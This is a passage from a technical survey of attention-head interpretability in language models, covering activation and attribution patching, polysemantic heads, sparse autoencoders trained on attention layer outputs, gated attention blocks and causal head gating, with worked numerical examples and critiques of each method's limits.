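Testing every combination of heads is feasible for small groups. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) selected five heads for each of several tasks in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested all 31 non-empty subsets of each set. In a Qwen model, a single head dominated on arithmetic. In a Llama model, the effect on questions about digits came from the five heads as a group. This is evidence that heads can matter as a group, though it doesn't show what they compute together.

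Quirke also tested whether a head that scores well on the usual measures carries the computation it seems to. On time arithmetic in the Qwen model, removing five heads hurt performance, and restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the heads' activations from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but in the control, moving activations between prompts for the same computation raised it by 1.34. So the heads had carried general context from the other prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and some of the results lack confidence intervals.

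### A faster estimate and its blind spots

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. That is manageable for a few hundred heads, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test on one 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model, if each position counts separately. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

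$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

The first factor is how much the activation would change, and the second is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in that activation. The estimate is accurate if the effect on the output grows in proportion to the size of the change. Anthropic warned early on that normalisation can break this assumption.

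Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. One comes from the softmax. Suppose a head's scores for two sources are 10 and 0, so that it puts 99.995% of its attention on the first. If patching the first source's key lowers its score to 0, the attention falls to 50%. But near 99.995%, the attention hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.045 percentage points and understates the key's importance by a factor of about a thousand.

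Their repair is to recompute the attention pattern with the patched query or key, and only then use the linear approximation for the rest of the model:

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}} = (A^{\text{patched}} - A^{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

For all the queries and keys together, this costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other failure comes from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the result by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop, the repair for this, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the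 estimate jumps to 5. In a 12-layer model, this raises the average from 0.05 to 0.5. (That it equals the true effect here is luck.)

The improved method, AtP\*, combines both repairs. On a pair of test prompts in Pythia-12B, the repairs reduced the number of important attention components that the estimate missed, mostly through the softmax repair. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top candidates with real activation patching, and patching random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. But because AtP\* approximates activation patching, even a perfect estimate would understate the importance of a head that has a backup, and would still give the two heads in the three-task example scores that don't add up.

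### Heads with several roles

The scores also depend on the texts tested. Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim illustrated this in 2023 with one head in a four-layer model without MLPs. They collected about 5 million rows of its attention patterns from 5,000 samples of web text and code. The head sometimes attended to the last few tokens and sometimes acted as an induction head. In code, it often attended from an indented line break to an earlier line break with a deeper indent.

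They then wrote prompts for each behaviour and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text at the relevant position. Correct predictions fell from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on the previous-token prompts. A researcher who had used only one kind of prompt would have found only one of these roles. Many of the head's patterns fitted none of the categories they had defined, so it may well have more roles.

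*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads across a broad range of texts. The tool plots all of a model's heads by measures such as how often they attend like an induction head. For a chosen head, it shows the texts with the strongest attention, the tokens that most often send and receive it, and a low-dimensional map of the head's queries, keys and outputs. It can also break down attention scores and outputs by known features.

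The team studied one of the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines. As expected, it attends from one line break to an earlier one. It also attends from the second half of a long word to the first half, and from "776" to "1" when the tokeniser splits the year 1776 into those two pieces. The three behaviours formed separate clusters on all the maps, so the team is fairly confident that they are distinct. But neither the attention patterns nor the features showed exactly which years trigger the third behaviour. When the team tested one year after another, the head attended strongly only for years between 1000 and 1986.

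Another head seemed at first to have one narrow role, choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it attended most strongly contained such a question. The team's best guess is that it has one broad role, which is to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they examined few examples and partly because the description is too vague to test.

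They also found a head that attends to the odd one out. In 185 artificial sentences listing four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was therefore still attending to the odd one out, but based on information that the token itself doesn't show.

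A head can have several roles without sharing any of them with other heads. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write each of its behaviours in a different direction, which lets later layers distinguish them using that head's output alone. A polysemantic head therefore doesn't prove superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their three-role head involves any.

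Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention units are spread over several heads, but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They exclude the line-breaking heads in Haiku, which add up their estimates to count characters, because each of those heads makes sense by itself. They want a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear only in the group.

HeadVis may also be poorly suited to finding what the team is looking for. So far, the team has examined one pair of tokens at a time, which they note hides any logic that depends on competition between source tokens. Both heads in the toy model that names pairs by elimination rely on this kind of competition.

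Toy models show that heads can share a role that isn't visible in any one of them. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained to track several independent hidden factors, a task for which theory gives the exact update the model should make. The task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions to each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one, and some contributed to several. A head's attention pattern could look meaningless while the heads together performed the predicted update. The paper recovers this update by combining the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write along each factor's own directions. This method requires knowing those directions, which nobody knows in advance for a trained language model.

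## Can a dictionary of the layer's output separate shared computations?

A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a whole attention layer can pick out a computation that several heads perform together, because it learns features from the heads' combined output, not from each head separately. It can also show how much each head contributed to a feature, but not why those heads attended where they did.

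Most of the evidence comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a workshop paper by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues. They trained SAEs on every attention layer of GPT-2 small, on the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L, and on one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger open model from Google.

### One dictionary for all the heads

Kissane and colleagues took each head's averaged values, before the output weights, and joined them end to end. At destination $i$, in a layer with $H$ heads, this gives

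$$z_i = [z_i^1, z_i^2, \dots, z_i^H], \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

The output matrix is linear, so they expected to find the same features before and after it. They worked before it because each entry of $z_i$ still belongs to a known head there. They also chose a single SAE for the whole layer, because separate SAEs for each head would miss any feature that exists only as a combination of heads.

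The SAE approximates $z$ by $\hat z = b + \sum_k f_k d_k$, where $d_k$ is a dictionary direction and $f_k \ge 0$ is its coefficient. In its basic form, the training loss is

$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this penalty as a competition in which each feature must improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its size. Every $d_k$ has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

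To test the dictionaries, Kissane and colleagues replaced $z$ with $\hat z$ while the model ran and measured how much worse it predicted text. On their scale, 100% means the predictions were no worse, and 0% means they were as bad as when $z$ is replaced with zeros. They also judged whether 30 random entries from each dictionary had clear meanings.

| Model | Average active entries | Loss recovered | Interpretable entries |
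|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, second layer | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97% |
| Gemma-2B, one layer | 90 | 75% | 66% |

These results are decent, but weaker than they look. Replacing a layer's output with zeros does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction recovers much of the difference. Two of the researchers did the rating, and they left out dead entries, which almost never activate. With 30 entries rated per dictionary, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%.

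### Splitting a feature by head and source

Direct feature attribution traces a feature's activation back to particular heads and source tokens. Before the ReLU, the coefficient of entry $k$ is the dot product of $z_i$ with an encoder vector $w_k$, plus a bias $b_k$. Since $z_i$ consists of one block per head, one can cut $w_k$ into matching blocks:

$$f_k^{\text{pre}} = b_k + \sum_h (w_k^h)^\top z_i^h$$

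Each $z_i^h$ is itself a sum over source positions, and substituting it gives

$$f_k^{\text{pre}} = b_k + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_k^h)^\top W_V^h\, x_j$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one head and one source token. Summing over source tokens gives a head's contribution to the layer's output, and summing over heads gives a source token's contribution.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a feature activates inside questions that start with "Which". One head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Which", and applying the encoder to the head's value there gives 5, so this head adds 3 to the activation from that token. A second head puts 0.3 of its attention on the same token, where the encoder gives 4, which adds 1.2. If all other terms add 0.3 and the bias is −0.5, the activation is 4, with 4.2 coming from "Which" and −0.2 from everything else.

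This split is exact only if we hold the attention patterns fixed. Replacing "Which" with "What" could also change the patterns, so the activation might not fall by 4.2.

Kissane and colleagues also apply the method recursively, tracing a feature back to features in earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, they traced a feature at the end of the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". It depended mainly on the "is" position, where part of its input came from a feature about "Dave" that an earlier attention layer had written there. The tracing can't continue through MLP layers because they aren't linear.

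### What attention layers write

Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features each predict one particular token by induction. Local context features stay active for a short stretch, such as the rest of a question. High-level context features can stay active for most of a text, such as one about pets.

The most thoroughly tested example is an induction feature for "board" in GELU-2L. It activates on the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black". It stays off when the model predicts "board" for other reasons, as when a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard stops at "chalk". When Kissane and colleagues deleted the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, so in this case the dictionary recovered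 part of what a single head does.

The same head had many such features, each for its own token. Of 586 features attributed mainly to this head, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 in a control group. At one feature per token, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might need 50,000 features for induction alone. GPT-2 small also had other kinds of features, including some that continue a sequence from 16 to 17 and some that suppress a token already in the text. One feature in a late layer predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half", which surprised the researchers because checking for a number followed by "and" seems more natural for an MLP.

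Features also clarified a signal that scores for single heads had left vague. In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads pass on information about where the repeated name first appeared. Kissane and colleagues deleted the features of one layer one at a time, and the three that mattered most all seemed to depend on whether the repeated name had come before or after "and" in a phrase like "John and Mary". They then tested this without the SAE, by patching in the outputs of the two induction layers from other prompts. When the other prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When the other prompts differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it retained 43%.

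They couldn't repeat this for the whole circuit because the SAEs reconstructed the relevant outputs too poorly from layer 7 onwards (counting from zero). Those layers contain the name movers, which are among the best-known candidates for a unit that several heads share.

### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

A dictionary of the layer can also help answer the older question of what each head does. Each direction $d_k$ has a block for every head. Kissane and colleagues calculated a head's share of the feature by dividing the length of its block by the total length of all the blocks. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they examined the ten features with the largest shares.

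Early heads mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. Features became more abstract in the middle layers, where some heads specialised in phrases about reasons or distances, and those in the last layer were again largely grammatical. The method also recovered the known roles of several heads, which suggests that it finds real structure.

For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another 8 had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had features of exactly two kinds. The other 118 were more mixed. The researchers treat only the first 14 as candidates for a single role, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have several roles. This estimate depends on how broadly one defines a role. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 (layer 5, head 10, counting from zero) raise the probability of words that fit the current context. The researchers count it as mixed because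 the contexts are unrelated, but one could also call it a general context head.

They confirmed the result for one head, 10.2, without using features. This head seemed both to copy digits and to complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. Deleting it hurt performance on each task more than deleting any other head in its layer.

However, the survey provides little evidence about shared computations, because picking the features with the largest share for one head favours features that depend on that head alone. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses behaviour that relies on several heads, including attention head superposition.

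The dictionary did help explain why models have several induction heads that look redundant. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 mostly activated when at least two preceding tokens matched the earlier text, while those of head 5.5 needed only one match. To check this, the researchers built random sequences with repeats of different lengths and measured how much each head attended to the token that induction would predict. With a one-token match, head 5.1 gave that token less than 0.3 of its attention, while head 5.5 gave it about 0.7. With longer matches, head 5.1's share rose above 0.7.

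They then took real texts in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one of the matching tokens, so that only one match was left. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. So although the OV circuits of these two heads do similar things, their QK circuits respond to different evidence. In an earlier study of a two-layer model, two induction heads both attended more to longer matches, so this difference may not be general.

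### A feature from three heads

The clearest case of a feature that several heads write together is a feature for questions starting with "Which" in the second layer of GELU-2L. Its high activations occur almost only on the tokens after "Which", and it raises the probability of a question mark. Kissane and colleagues split its activation among the attention heads over 10 million tokens and found that three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance.

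They also split the feature's activation by source token. Across all heads, "Which" tokens explained more than half of the variance, and more than 95% when the activation was above 2. This is useful progress on a distributed computation, because a researcher who looked at one head at a time would see only part of the signal. The dictionary collects the parts in one feature, and the split by source traces them to the same token.

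It is less clear whether this is one attention unit. The heads' attention patterns are similar but not identical. In some texts with two instances of "Which", one head attends mainly to the later one and another attends about equally to both. The three heads could be performing versions of the same search, or different searches that happen to find the same word. For example, one head might attend to question words and another to the first word of a sentence. The feature would look the same in either case, because the dictionary receives only the heads' outputs.

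Nor is it evidence of attention head superposition, since a single shared feature doesn't show how many units the layer has.

### Why the penalty favours joint entries

A dictionary can find a shared computation in the invented layer that does three tasks with two heads, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Head 1 adds (2, 0, 1.5) to the logits of a, b and c, and head 2 adds (0, 2, 1.5). When both are active, the output is (2, 2, 3), so the model predicts c.

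Suppose we train an SAE on this output. It can describe the joint output with two entries, one for each head. Each head's output has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, so the coefficients sum to 5. It can also add a third entry that points towards (2, 2, 3). That vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.12$, so a single coefficient of 4.12 is enough. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty.

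If both heads are often active together, training should favour a separate dictionary entry for their joint output. The top token of that output is c, so the entry would reveal the task we miss when we label each head by its own top token.

The incentive is even stronger if we train on the joined averages, as Kissane and colleagues did. Suppose each head's average is a single number, 2.5 when the head is active and 0 otherwise. The joint activation is then (2.5, 2.5), with a length of only 3.54, because the two heads occupy separate coordinates. The SAE can detect this case with the encoder

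$$f_c = \text{ReLU}(1.41\, z^1 + 1.41\, z^2 - 3.54)$$

One active head contributes 3.54, which the bias cancels. Two active heads contribute 7.07, which leaves 3.54 after the bias. Direct feature attribution would correctly give each head an equal share of this feature, but an entry that responded to either head alone could have the same equal shares. The bias, which belongs to neither head, makes this entry respond only when both are active.

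However, the same argument applies to any two outputs that often occur together. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, and it is less unless both vectors point the same way. A joint entry therefore lowers the penalty even if the two heads are doing unrelated things. The only drawback is that it takes up a place in the dictionary, so the combination has to be common enough to justify it. We therefore can't infer from an entry for c whether the model treats c as a separate task.

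An informal post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, raises this concern about SAEs in general, arguing that the penalty may make them learn common combinations instead of individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this with only two hidden dimensions. One of its authors later accepted that the intended features weren't the true features of the first dataset, so that part of the experiment doesn't show what the title claims. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) reports that SAE entries do blend different kinds of information in practice, and proposes an extra training penalty to discourage this. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrower ones, as *A is for Absorption* describes, so the number of entries isn't a count of the model's units.

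Even a perfect entry for c would leave out half of the computation. It would show that both heads were active and what they wrote, but not why they were active, which depends on their QK circuits. Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they partly addressed it in the indirect-object circuit. They followed the output of an induction layer through one S-inhibition head and into the query of one name mover, then wrote the resulting attention scores as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts. This helps explain why a head attends, but it required a second set of SAEs for the residual stream and covers only one path into one head.

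### Low-dimensional outputs and unused entries

Later work has focused on making these dictionaries larger, with fewer dead entries. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs use fewer dimensions than other activations, and that SAEs trained on them have far more dead entries. They studied the layer's output after multiplication by the output matrix. Direct feature attribution still works there because the output is a sum over heads, but a dictionary direction no longer has a separate block for each head.

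They measured dimension by effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary and gives each a size $\sigma_k$. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_l \sigma_l$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally important, and about 1.4 when one has 90% of the total and the other 10%. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank was generally around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. But in two of the researchers' additional tests on Qwen models, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

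They traced much of the effect to the output matrix, which further compresses the joined averages. Their intuitive explanation is that attention head superposition makes the heads write into overlapping spaces. This is possible, but overlap is weak evidence for it, since two heads with unrelated attention units could write to the same dimensions just because later layers read from there.

As a result, SAEs trained on attention outputs can have many dead entries, which Wang, Ge and colleagues define as entries that never activate over 10 million tokens. In one Llama layer, with 32,768 entries and 64 active at a time, 55% of the entries for attention outputs were dead, compared with 8% for the residual stream. In an earlier layer, the figures were 76% and 0.06%.

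A plausible reason is that training starts from random directions, many of which may lie largely outside the space that the activations occupy. Such directions produce small coefficients. These SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients on each input, so these directions are rarely used, and a direction that is never used doesn't learn from the reconstruction error. The proposed remedy is to find the 768 directions along which the activations vary most and project all the initial dictionary directions into the space they span.

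With 50 active entries per input, this reduced the number of dead entries from about 16,000 to 4. The reconstruction error fell by only about 5%, so the revived entries added little for their number. In a dictionary with a million entries, the new starting point and a different optimiser together reduced the share of dead entries from 87% to below 1%. The same starting point also helped with Lorsa, a replacement layer that takes a different approach to shared heads.

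Wang, Ge and colleagues found a strong correlation between low effective rank and dead entries, but say that the causal mechanism is unresolved. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another explanation that isn't specific to attention. If a few dimensions have extreme values, the average activation can lie far from zero, and entries that point away from that average never activate. Identical SAEs had almost no dead entries on GPT-2, but 72% of their entries were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The two explanations could each be right for different models.

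Fewer dead entries make a dictionary more efficient, but not necessarily better at separating attention units. Keeping a fixed number of coefficients favors joint entries, as the penalty does, because a joint entry uses one coefficient where two separate entries would use two. A dictionary with a million live entries has room for many more combinations of heads, including combinations that the model never uses as a unit.

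## Can gates keep heads from interfering?

Gates limit what each head can write, whereas a dictionary of a layer's output describes what the heads have already written together. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies part of a head's computation, so 0 switches that part off and 1 leaves it unchanged. In toy models, gates can give each skip-trigram its own head. In real language models, researchers have mostly used gates to find which heads a task needs, or to retrain a model so that it needs fewer.

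### The gated attention block

Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey wanted to undo one kind of sharing, in which heads in the same layer add to and cancel each other's outputs. Their research note *Gated attention blocks* proposes training a new layer, with more heads, to reproduce the output of the original. Each new head has the usual query, key, value and output weights, plus a gate for every pair of destination and source.

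The head computes this gate from two numbers. It multiplies the residual stream at the destination by a set of weights and adds a bias to get a query gate $\tilde q^h_i$, and does the same at the source, with different weights, to get a key gate $\tilde k^h_j$. It then multiplies the two numbers and clamps the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$g^h_{ij} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \tilde q^h_i\, \tilde k^h_j)\big)$$

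The gate multiplies the attention pattern after the softmax, so the output of the whole block is

$$\hat o_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} g^h_{ij}\, A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

Unlike an ordinary head, a gated head can close all its gates and write nothing.

Two ordinary heads handle the skip-trigrams [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5] by adding and cancelling. In a gated block, one head can have a query gate of 1 on token 1 and a key gate of 1 on token 0, with zeros everywhere else. Its gate is open only for that pair of tokens, and its OV circuit can raise the logit of 4. A second head does the same for tokens 2 and 0 and raises the logit of 5. When the text ends in 1, the second head writes nothing, so no cancellation is needed.

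### The sparsity penalty

The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(o, \hat o) + \alpha P$$

The first is the mean squared error between the outputs of the original layer and the gated block. The second is a penalty on having several heads' gates open for the same pair of positions. For each pair, it is the 0.6-norm of the gates across heads:

$$P_{ij} = \Big(\sum_h (g^h_{ij})^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

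The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, about 1.59 for two half-open gates and about 2.52 for four quarter-open gates, although the gates sum to 1 in each case. Training therefore favours concentrating a computation in one head. Training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the value or output weights, so the researchers keep those weights at a fixed size.

### Results on toy models

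The researchers trained one-layer models on random 11-token sequences with three, four or five skip-trigrams built in. Each model had one fewer head than there were skip-trigrams. They then trained a gated block with twice as many heads to imitate each model's attention layer.

The researchers counted a skip-trigram as belonging to one head if the model still predicted the right token after they deleted any one or more of the other heads. In the four-head model, four of the skip-trigrams already passed this test. The fifth, [0] … [4] → [9], depended on all four heads. In the eight-head gated block, every skip-trigram passed, including the fifth. The method also worked on the two smaller models and on models whose weights they had set by hand to contain this kind of sharing.

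This is a clean result, but it's hard to tell how much of it comes from the gates. The block has eight heads and only five skip-trigrams to learn, so each skip-trigram could have its own head. The researchers also didn't extensively compare the gated block with an ordinary eight-head layer, or with a gated one trained without the penalty, though they do report that the design choices helped while they were tuning the method. The test also measures only the top prediction, so it could miss interference too small to change it.

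It is also unclear whether the block explains the original layer. If the original uses the two-head if-statement, the gated version produces the same outputs with a different algorithm, a separate lookup for each skip-trigram. The researchers say they didn't study in detail whether the internal behaviour matches. To keep the block closer to the original, they tried starting it from copies of the original weights plus noise, but random weights separated the skip-trigrams more reliably.

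### What the penalty misses

The penalty compares heads only at the same pair of positions, so it has no effect on heads that attend to different source tokens. In the toy model that identifies a pair of tokens by elimination, one head attends to 3 and the other to 4. Each pair of positions has one open gate, so the total penalty is 2. The total would also be 2 if a single head opened both gates, so the penalty does not favor using one head.

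A commenter on *Gated attention blocks* pointed out that heads in different layers can also share a computation, but the penalty covers only one layer. They argued that a two-layer model with enough skip-trigrams to learn would run out of pairs of heads within each layer and start pairing heads across layers.

The other gap concerns computations that need two heads because they move more information than one head can carry. Suppose three heads do three such tasks, with heads 1 and 2 doing task A, heads 2 and 3 doing task B, and heads 3 and 1 doing task C. With six heads, each task could have its own pair. But two gates are open during every task in either arrangement, so the penalty is about 3.17 per task both ways and doesn't favour separate pairs. One of the researchers agreed, and thought that variants of the method might handle other kinds of sharing within a layer, but that it doesn't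 currently work across layers.

The commenter also found the method rather specifically designed for skip-trigrams, and the toy setup gives little reason to think otherwise. The models have no MLPs, normalisation or position information, and every token has its own dimension. If the penalty was too strong, the block learned nothing, and if it was too weak, the heads still shared computations. The researchers could tell when the strength was right because they knew which skip-trigrams they had put in, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

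Even in the toy models, skip-trigrams may be the wrong units. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe's note about the elimination task, argued that a one-layer attention model isn't a set of skip-trigrams. If so, it's unsurprising that training doesn't give each skip-trigram its own head, and a gated block that does so divides the computation into units that weren't in the original model.

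Nobody appears to have published work applying the gated block to a real language model. Mathwin, who posts as cmathw, seems to have posted no follow-up as of August 2025. The nearest attempt is by Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a wide replacement layer without gates. It produced some interpretable heads, but the team couldn't resolve the training difficulties.

Some recent language models use gated attention to improve performance. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each head has one gate per destination, which scales the head's whole output there. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) studies gates of this kind and finds that they work best when each head has its own. These gates don't compare heads or penalise them for sharing a computation.

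### One gate per head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) finds which heads a task needs without changing the model's weights. It gives each head a single gate, the same for every text in a dataset, which scales the head's output before the output weights are applied. Because training adjusts all the gates together, the method can find groups of heads that scoring each head separately would misjudge.

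The loss for a set of gates $G$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term is low when the gated model gives a high probability to the correct continuation $y$ of each prompt $x$. The second term uses $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate and has its extreme values cut off. This term pushes gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

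A learned gate might end up near 1 because the head is important, or just because closing it would make no difference. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from there twice, once pushing the gates open to get $G^+$ and once pushing them closed to get $G^-$. The push moves the gates of heads that don't matter but has little effect on the gates of heads that do.

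| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Effect of deleting the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | The model does worse |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | The model does better |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | Little or no change |

A head with $G^+ = 0.98$ and $G^- = 0.03$, for example, gets an irrelevance score of 0.95.

Joint fitting helps in the invented layer that does three tasks with two heads, where direct attribution gives the wrong result for both heads. When the answer is c, closing either gate lowers its probability from 58% to 35%, so the fit keeps both open and both heads count as facilitating. The gates don't show whether the two heads carry out one unit together or two units whose outputs happen to add up.

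### Roles that depend on other heads

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on datasets of mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Deleting heads in order of their scores changed performance as predicted. About a quarter of the heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax and common sense, compared with 53% on mathematics. Nearly two thirds had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5 on syntax and common sense.

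The set of facilitating heads varied a lot between runs. On syntax, 0.7% to 1.5% of a model's heads facilitated in all ten runs, but 68% to 73% did in at least one. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

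Backups would explain part of this. If either of two heads can do a job, pressure to close gates will leave one open, and chance can determine which. Each head would then facilitate in some runs and be irrelevant in others. But backups don't explain why some heads switch between facilitating and interfering. On syntax, 51% to 59% of a model's heads interfered in at least one run and 68% to 73% facilitated in at least one run, so at least 19% of the heads in every model received both labels.

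The two-head if-statement shows how this can happen. The cancelling head improves the model's predictions while the first head is active, but makes them worse when the first head's gate is closed, because it then subtracts from the logit of a token that nothing has raised. It's unclear how many of the switches in Llama have a similar cause. The figures probably overstate how often roles change, because counting any label that appears in at least one of ten runs also picks up chance variation.

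A broad dataset can also mix several tasks. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to preserve one form of a task while disabling another. They used six simple tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and presented each through either ten examples or a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. Gates that disabled learning from examples reduced accuracy from examples to zero on the held-out task, but often barely changed accuracy from instructions. For plurals, though, accuracy from instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Gates that disabled following instructions cut accuracy from instructions on plurals from 98% to zero, but lowered accuracy from examples only to 92%. The two skills seem to rely on partly separate heads, though they share heads for some tasks.

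Later work adapts the method to narrower questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model answers a question or abstains. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they added gates for MLP layers and fitted all the gates to the gap between the top answering token and the top abstaining token. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered, and the set was generally stable across random starting points. The set may be stable because a narrow decision has fewer alternative circuits than a whole syntax benchmark, but they also changed the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower task. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same pair of fits to study overconfident errors.

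A head that is irrelevant on one dataset can still matter elsewhere. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, learned on-off gates for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL and switched off 729 of them. The model then predicted Wikipedia text slightly better, but the number of training passages it could recite word for word from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. Gates fitted to a different benchmark switched off a different set of heads and also reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is distributed across heads. However, deleting 729 random heads ruined the model's predictions and reduced recitation further, to 140 passages, so recitation may just be easy to disrupt.

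### Training a model to attend less

The gates can also become part of the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training a finished language model so that each head attends to as few tokens as possible. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey had tried gates that are fully open or fully closed, but couldn't train them stably. Draye and colleagues get such gates by sampling, where the gate for each head and each pair of positions is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The gate then multiplies the ordinary attention pattern.

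Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model still predicts text about as well as before:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

Here the sum also runs over all heads and layers, $\theta$ is the model's weights, CE is the usual next-token loss and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original model's loss. The pressure to close gates increases while the model's loss is below $\tau$ and eases when it is above. Unlike the penalty in the gated attention block, this one counts every open gate equally and doesn't specifically target heads that attend to the same token.

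In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, which is far less than one source token per head and destination, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

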